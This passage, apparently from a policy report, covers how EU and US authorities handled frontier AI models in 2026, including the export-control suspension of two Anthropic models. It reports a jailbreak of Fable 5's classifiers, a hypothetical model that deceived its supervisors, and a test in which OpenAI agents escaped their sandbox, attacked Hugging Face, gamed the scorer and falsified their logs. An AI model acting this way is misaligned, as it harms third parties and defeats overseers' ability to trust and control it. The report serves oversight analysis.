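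The Commission sent both companies more questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Uuk adds that the Commission asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. The answer could affect how far testers can rely on a model's written reasoning.

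Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Her remarks, reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), suggest a weakness in a system that depends on reporting, since a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The word "investigating" in the October news may also have been inaccurate, because Virkkunen described investigations as a possible next step after the requests for information.

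By the end of November the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a fine against a model developer. Four months is short by the standard of its platform cases, and the Commission normally begins with requests for information. But the summer's incidents involved real break-ins, and the Commission had still not publicly required any company to change a model. Benifei told AFP, the French news agency, that the AI Office had far too few staff for the risks.

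### The invented case in Europe

Suppose the developer in the invented case has signed the Code and plans to include Europe in its release. Its model is above the threshold, so the Commission already knows about it. Three weeks before the release, an institute in an EU country passes on its evidence of deception.

The Commission could reasonably treat this as a possible loss of control, because the Code names deception as a source of that risk. It could ask for the developer's test results, a description of the retraining and access to both versions. The developer might reply that the Act does not yet apply to an unreleased model, but that reply would be weaker if staff were already using the model to run services for customers. The developer's claim that the old results concern a different model would also be weak, because the guidelines treat both versions as one model.

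Three weeks contain 15 working days. If the developer took five to answer and the AI Office spent the next five testing the retrained model, the normal 10 days for a response would end a week after release. The Commission could shorten this only by showing urgency, which would be hard when nobody has been harmed and the new version passes the developer's tests. A measure taken after release could still remove the model from the European market, unless the developer had published its weights.

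The evidence might not justify a withdrawal, because the Commission would have to connect the model's false reports to a systemic risk across the EU. If new tests found no deception, the Commission would struggle to show a serious and substantiated concern. If the tests found deception again, it could defend a request for outside monitoring or a limited release, and a withdrawal if the company refused.

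The company would also have to explain in its model report why it considered the risk acceptable. If it left out the deception it had found before retraining, the Commission could treat the report as misleading, and it could fine the company for a false answer to a formal request. A developer that expected such questions might postpone its European launch and release the model elsewhere on the planned date. The Commission could not prevent that, and the company's staff outside Europe could keep using the model.

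## April to July 2026: the United States shuts down two released models

In June 2026, the American government used export law to force a company to switch off two frontier models, even though President Trump had signed an order ten days earlier that left testing before release voluntary for developers. The European Commission could not enforce its own rules until seven weeks after the shutdown.

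### Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself by deciding not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and Anthropic shared it only with selected partners to prevent misuse, according to *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, a Cato Institute commentary (Frazier, 2026). No law required Anthropic to limit access. Another developer could have sold an equally capable model to anyone, and no American statute plainly allowed officials to prevent the sale.

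Anthropic spent much of the spring in talks with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies about how the government should handle such models. In early June, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should have the power to "block or deter deployment" of a model that outside assessors had found to pose unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The administration chose a voluntary approach.

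### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of it concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things.

The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. The order contains no threshold. Because the tests are classified, a developer may have trouble predicting whether its next model will qualify, though the agencies can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

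The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered model. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", down from 90 days in a May draft. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, and officials could learn more about the model while the partners use it. The agencies finished the framework in August but did not publish it.

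Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. Officials cannot use section 3 to require licences, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order. Anthropic could not have sued on the basis of the order, because section 5 gives companies no right to enforce it in court.

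Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold, so a model that deceived its supervisors but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework. Three days later Trump signed a separate memorandum that does cover behaviour. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable. This could lead an agency to reject a misaligned model for its own use, but the memorandum gives the agency no power to keep the model from anyone else. The research service also warned that the voluntary framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short to find the risks.

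### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was open to the public, and its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. In the preceding weeks, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

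At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main provision. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

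He did not order Anthropic to cut off American users. But the letter took effect at once, and the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

On 14 June, cybersecurity specialists published an open letter asking the government to reconsider. AI Village, which helped draft the letter, accepts that states may regulate AI companies but wanted a more transparent process, according to its *On Fable and Export Controls*. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that more than 80 executives and experts signed. The next day, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.

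Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that it removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that he could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restriction until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that an item will reach someone who should not have it.

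| Dates | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved organisations, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The public, with an added filter | Approved organisations, with others under discussion |

Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. The export controls no longer applied to Mythos 5 after 30 June, but Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to its other Glasswing partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who received the model after the controls ended.

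### A disputed bypass

Lutnick did not explain in his first letter why the restrictions were necessary. Much of what the public knows about his reasons comes from Anthropic, current and former officials, and press reports based on unnamed sources.

All sides agree that a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards came first. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt the model into identifying software weaknesses, which its classifiers should have prevented. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the flaw, and a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then spoke to Amodei.

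The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was and what happened in those conversations. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. By his account, which Rozenshtein summarises, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had exposed a few minor, already known weaknesses.

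Anthropic later acknowledged that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a weakness. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all eight produced the same demonstration. These tests are good evidence that the reported results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have achieved by developing the technique further, and Anthropic ran them itself. The government has published no results that would let outsiders check either account.

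*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report of another possible motive: officials feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the decision at a House hearing. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. When members asked whether his agency had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose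 failure led to the order. Kessler could still be right, because strong safeguards may leave too much risk when the model is unusually good at hacking, but he did not make that argument in detail.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's agency, can use these letters to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. They take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. BIS had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

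The letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the Commerce Department to place interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules under that Act, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

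Four members of the House of Representatives from both parties questioned each ground in a letter to Lutnick of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what facts showed a risk of use by foreign military intelligence, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before identifying a technology as emerging. Kessler later told the House that "is informed" letters do not need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That statement covers the form of the letter, but not whether section 4817 required a separate process before Lutnick could use it against these models.

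### Whether access counts as an export

To apply these provisions to an ordinary Fable 5 user, the department must show that the export rules cover the model, that letting someone use it counts as an export, and that the provision it relies on covers that person. Lawyers have raised doubts about each point.

The rules cover technology, defined as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, note that the letter identified no such item, and that the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. A Biden-era regulation of January 2025 placed controls on model weights, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

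The meaning of "export" is a bigger obstacle. When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer is sent abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with cloud computing, which BIS has treated as a service outside the regulations. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A similar problem arises with foreign users inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, design or code.

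The department could reply that access to a model gives away more than access to ordinary software because of the risk of distillation, a technique Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of slowly extracting something is therefore a weak argument that a company has already released it.

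Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. An answer containing working attack code might itself be controlled technology, and the user undoubtedly receives it. That could justify banning particular answers, but to justify banning all foreign use, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. The legal question would then depend on the disputed facts about the bypass. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

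Even if access is an export, section 744.22 may not reach most of the people the letter covered. A deemed export to a Canadian employee in California counts as an export to Canada, which that section does not list. The department could argue that anyone might pass the model's answers on to a listed country and that Anthropic could not tell who its users were. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but they found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person in the world.

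The strength of the government's position thus varies with what each person receives.

| Person | What the person receives | Fit with the export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee who works with the weights | The model's weights | Best, though section 744.22 covers only some countries |
| User in another country | Answers from a server in the United States | Doubtful, given BIS's earlier opinions |
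| Foreign user in the United States | Answers from the same server | Doubtful, because the user may receive no "release" of technology |
| American user | Answers from the same server | None, and the letter did not restrict this use |

The strongest legal claim was for controlling only the model weights, which would have done the least for security. Such a control would have left ordinary users' access unchanged and shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the flaw.

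In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology. Opponents of the order can argue that Congress would not need such a bill if BIS already had the power. That helps their case, but courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law.

Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside. It argued, among other things, that Lutnick had exceeded his powers and that the models and their answers are informational materials, which American sanctions law protects. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little to prohibit. The government had halted two models without first having to defend its interpretation of the law in court.

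### The arguments for and against the order

Supporters of the order appeal to the purpose of export controls. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless points out that the controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and regards a frontier model as the kind of technology with both civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 used the same underlying model, so a serious failure of its safeguards would have given anyone with an account access to those skills.

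Hoefer describes two approaches to intervention, in which officials act only if a model gives an adversary something new, or act whenever it has a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Anthropic's defence assumes the first approach. Hoefer thinks the second is more reasonable than its critics admit, because no government can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the second approach could justify restricting almost all of them. The second approach is also much easier to apply, since officials do not need to know what every other model can do. Hoefer worries that governments will adopt it more for convenience than by deliberate choice.

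Anthropic complied with the order but called it disproportionate. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible today, and that withdrawing a model for every narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It did not dispute that a government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it wanted that power to come from a statute with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order met none of those standards.

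Frazier, who does not share the company's commercial interest, makes a similar case. He argues that people should be able to know the rules in advance, that officials should act only with clear authority, and that the government should treat similar cases alike. Anthropic, not the government, announced the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable skills. The administration was also in a separate legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had tried to label a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restrictions. This does not prove that officials acted out of hostility, but without published criteria, Anthropic had no good way to show that they had treated it differently from other developers.

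The order also hindered security work, because organisations that used Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks. Frazier cites a security executive's view that the information in Amazon's findings was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

On the other hand, the order led Anthropic to train a new classifier that, by the company's own account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for research. Carpenter and Ezell's account of drug approval may explain why, because a firm that cannot sell its product will do much more to satisfy the regulator. The government gained this leverage from a letter whose legal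 basis was uncertain.

Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it needs, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure. A government could use the scale to decide when to restrict a model, but the companies designing it would be the ones facing those restrictions. The scale also would not measure misalignment.

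### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready for release while Fable 5 was still offline. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities in advance. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, it released the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company limited the release at the government's request.

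The White House's cyber and science offices had raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, which relies on a report by The Information. The administration wanted time for the intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step while the government worked out a repeatable process under the June order. According to CNA, Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

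OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after a competitor lost its two best models overnight. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. The president had called the framework voluntary, but it was now backed by the threat of an export licence requirement. Any developer that refused a request would have to decide whether to challenge the department's reading of the law in court.

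### How far the power reaches

The American government stopped the two hosted models faster than any other authority has stopped a model of comparable capability. Anthropic switched off both within hours of receiving the letter, whereas the European Commission must normally give a developer at least 10 working days to respond to a measure. But the shutdown depended on Anthropic being unable to identify its foreign users. Under an identical letter, a developer that verified its customers' citizenship could keep a model running for Americans, and its American employees could keep using it internally. Export law therefore gives the government no clear power to stop domestic use or to prevent a company from training its next model.

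Lutnick's letters concerned where the models might go, and the dispute was over what users could make Fable 5 do by getting around its safeguards. Misalignment was not the reported reason for the order. The clearest public evidence of misconduct by Mythos 5 itself came from the UK AISI tests that began on 25 July, more than three weeks after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

In the invented case, CAISI could tell Commerce officials that the model had deceived its supervisors, and BIS could send an "is informed" letter within the three weeks before release. But deception alone does not show that foreign military intelligence would benefit from the model, and officials would struggle to explain why a model that sometimes misreports its own work is a technology essential to national security. If the model were also very good at hacking, the department could rely on that ability instead and cite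 the deception as a further concern. The developer might then satisfy the department by improving its filters against hacking, and release the model without showing that it had stopped deceiving people.

If the developer planned to publish the weights, export law would fit better in one respect, because sending weights abroad is much closer to a traditional export than answering questions from a server. But the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public, and no court has decided whether officials can use a licence requirement to prevent a first publication. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that open models have so far escaped export restrictions. Since nobody can recall a published model, officials would have to win the legal argument before its release.

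## July to December 2026: the unpublished American review framework

Eleven days after Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing AI models and data. The break-in happened during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a model that the company did not intend to release carried out much of the attack. Three weeks later, the White House finished its framework for reviewing models before release.

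### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability, according to its technical report on the incident. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and was meant to get software only through controlled channels such as Artifactory, an internal package store. From 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. There they found Hugging Face users' login credentials and used them along with flaws in the site's own systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the workers that serve the site's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

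Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems three days later and told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

Two staff members of METR, which measures what AI models can do, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote an outside account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was out of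 scope and unethical.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated. Anyone who judges a model by these records would have to allow for that. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report omits nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

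A government check at release would not have prevented the breach. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI would have had no reason to submit, and the damage happened during testing, before any review could begin. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been through a government review. Axios reported on 8 July, the day the agents first reached the internet, that the administration had approved the model's broad launch. That review concerned what customers and hostile states might do with the model, and customers would get a version with safeguards. OpenAI says the guardrails in its products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

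If the law had required OpenAI to report serious incidents during internal use, officials might have heard about a June compromise before the attack. On 26 June agents took administrator-level control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the system offline on 5 July, after it had crashed, and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The company accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. But a prompt report might have described only a security fault, because OpenAI's incident leaders did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another.

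### What is known of the framework

Executive Order 14409 gave the agencies until 1 August to design the framework, and the White House said they had met the deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October.

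Most of what outsiders know comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Axios. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises their account. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, and exempts open ones. Models sit in secure environments where several officials can examine them, and developers' employees face limits on using them during the 30-day review. The framework and its tests remain classified.

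If the detail about employees is accurate, the review affects internal use as well as release. The summary doesn't make clear whether employees lose all access. The limit would not have covered a prototype like the one in the July breach unless OpenAI had submitted it.

The framework exempts open models, whose release a government can never reverse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said he is somewhat worried about Chinese open models spreading in the United States. According to SBS News' *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, he mentioned auditing their weights as one response but would rather see American open models grow. He conceded, however, that none of the companies he named had reached the frontier. A review that slowed those companies would work against his aim.

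A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read it while open-source developers were largely left out. Large companies can therefore plan their releases around rules that smaller competitors have to guess.

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She acknowledges the case for classifying the tests, because an adversary could otherwise work out which attacks the government can detect. That reason does not apply to the rules on how long a review lasts, who decides, or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

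Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how officials have used the framework. The public knows about the restrictions on GPT-5.6 because OpenAI announced them. For the most prominent models since August, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, outsiders cannot tell whether officials did a full review or asked for changes. A staged release would not prove either, because a developer may limit access for its own reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. UK AISI published its findings on attacks that Astra made without being asked, but by November the American testing centre had stopped publishing its research.

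The open questions Conner listed in mid-October included which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework evidently did not prevent UK AISI from testing Astra before release.

### A licence in practice

Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, sets out his argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that the administration decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without explicit authority from Congress. No single step amounts to licensing, but he thinks the steps together do, because the June export controls showed every developer what might happen if it refused. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American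 Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion on 26 June, the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6.

Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to letting one president make such decisions in secret. In his hypothetical example, officials treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the Democrats the same access. There is no evidence that this has happened.

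His description fits GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had planned to release openly and held back until officials agreed. But a developer that ignored the framework could legally release its model, whereas selling an unlicensed drug is illegal. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that courts would quickly block a compulsory permit scheme with no plausible statutory basis. Making the framework voluntary also protects the government from legal challenge, because a company that agrees to wait has no order to contest.

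In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), lawyers from the American firm Cravath suggest that developers consider how taking part in the framework, or declining to, might affect their customers and their dealings with the government. They see taking part early as a chance to influence any later compulsory rules, but warn that it does not rule out intervention.

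### The accord of 29 September

After the summer's incidents, several company leaders called for slower development. On 29 September President Trump and six of them signed the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, which Trump calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the six: Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang, who then led the chip maker Nvidia.

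Each company promised four layers of control. Officials and company representatives met on 3 December and agreed dates for these layers, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Promise | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
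| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent board committee that receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The promises cover more than the executive order. They apply during training as well as deployment, mention alignment, and commit the companies to preventing models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways". They would clearly cover the Hugging Face breach. But they do not commit a company to stop training or delay a release when its controls reveal a fault. The auditor works for the company and sends its reports to the company's board.

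The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until then, compliance depends mostly on the companies. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Cato Institute notes that nobody has said which agency should judge compliance or what would count as a violation. A company's participation can continue after its leader leaves, at least formally. Nvidia still sent representatives to the December meeting, although Huang had left the company by mid-November.

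In a Cato commentary, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord's flexibility and sees one possible way to enforce it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can act against a company that breaks a public promise. It could easily act against a company that advertised an independent audit and never hired an auditor. But a company that released a model after its auditor found deception might have kept every promise in the document.

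### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in Trump's first term. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* names the other leading members as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. None of the members it names comes from the Commerce Department, which issued the June export controls.

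The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so its report would be due about 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and will also examine how existing powers could improve the reporting of AI incidents. It has no statute of its own, so any order to a developer would have to come from an agency that already has the power to issue one.

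The framework's main stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," arguing that the leading country can deal better with the dangers. This gives officials who would consider a halt a strong reason to avoid one, although they might accept a short delay to one company's model more readily than a general slowdown.

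### The powers behind a request

Michael made the threat behind the voluntary scheme explicit in October. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that he would use export controls and other executive tools against companies that did not cooperate with the government. In SBS News' fuller account, he cited the June action against Anthropic and said the president would respond urgently to a real problem. The measures he listed included stopping exports that might benefit an adversary and restricting foreigners' use of the software. All of them concern foreign access, as the June letters did.

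The government has other powers that could put pressure on a developer, though Congress wrote none of them to regulate AI models.

| Power | What officials could do | Difficulty in a misalignment case |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners may receive a model | They do not cover use by Americans |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, once the president declares an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
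| Defense Production Act | Demand information and give defence orders priority | It contains no plain power to forbid a product |
| Procurement ban | Stop agencies or defence contractors from using a model | Everyone else can still use it |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices | The FTC must show deception or harm to consumers |

The emergency powers look the broadest, but they exist to deal with foreign threats, and a model that misleads its developer in California is hard to describe as one. They also exempt informational materials, and Legion LegalTech relied on that exemption in its June lawsuit. The Defense Production Act is better suited to obtaining evidence. Biden used it in 2023 to require test results, and a president could do so again if Congress keeps renewing the Act.

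The administration has already used procurement against a frontier developer. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which prevents defence contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic sued. SBS News reports that Michael had pushed for the label after the company refused to remove safeguards. He also said he would keep Anthropic's models out of the Pentagon as long as the company built its moral principles into them. He criticised its decision to let Claude end conversations with abusive users, arguing that giving a model that kind of authority over people makes a loss of control more likely. The dispute shows that officials and developers can disagree about which behaviour is a fault, so officials with the power to act against models that deceive people could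 also use it against models that refuse requests.

The FTC may have the best claim over an incident like the July breach. The Cato Institute cites reports that the agency is investigating OpenAI over the loss of control that led to the attack. The FTC could argue that weak containment was an unfair practice. In 2015, a federal appeals court accepted that poor data security could be one, in the FTC's case against the hotel group Wyndham. A containment case would be difficult to bring before anyone had suffered harm, and it would take far longer than a review window. The likely remedy would be better containment.

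### Flexibility and discretion

The administration argues that binding rules would do more damage than the risks they address. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November, Trump said he opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. Earlier that month, Michael warned that the "535 legislators" in Congress could write rules that would kill the industry. He has compared developers who ask for stricter regulation to drunk drivers who want somebody else to stop the car.

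A more specific argument for flexibility is that models improve too quickly for Congress to fix a threshold by statute. GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier, had failed to take over. A test that separated dangerous models from ordinary ones in June might have been useless by September. Officials with discretion can also relax a measure quickly, as Lutnick did once Anthropic had improved its safeguards.

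The Cato Institute objects that this discretion has no limits. It argues that a president can declare a model unfit for release without meeting any threshold, publishing reasons or offering an appeal, and could use that power to punish a company for being "too woke". It describes Michael's threat as a possible case of jawboning, in which officials threaten sanctions to get an agreement they could not lawfully impose.

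Companies have some recourse to the courts, although Cato says they have none. Lutnick's letter cited a statute, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the usual judicial review, and Lutnick withdrew the controls before the court could rule. A developer would have to keep its best model off the market while it fought a case on narrow grounds.

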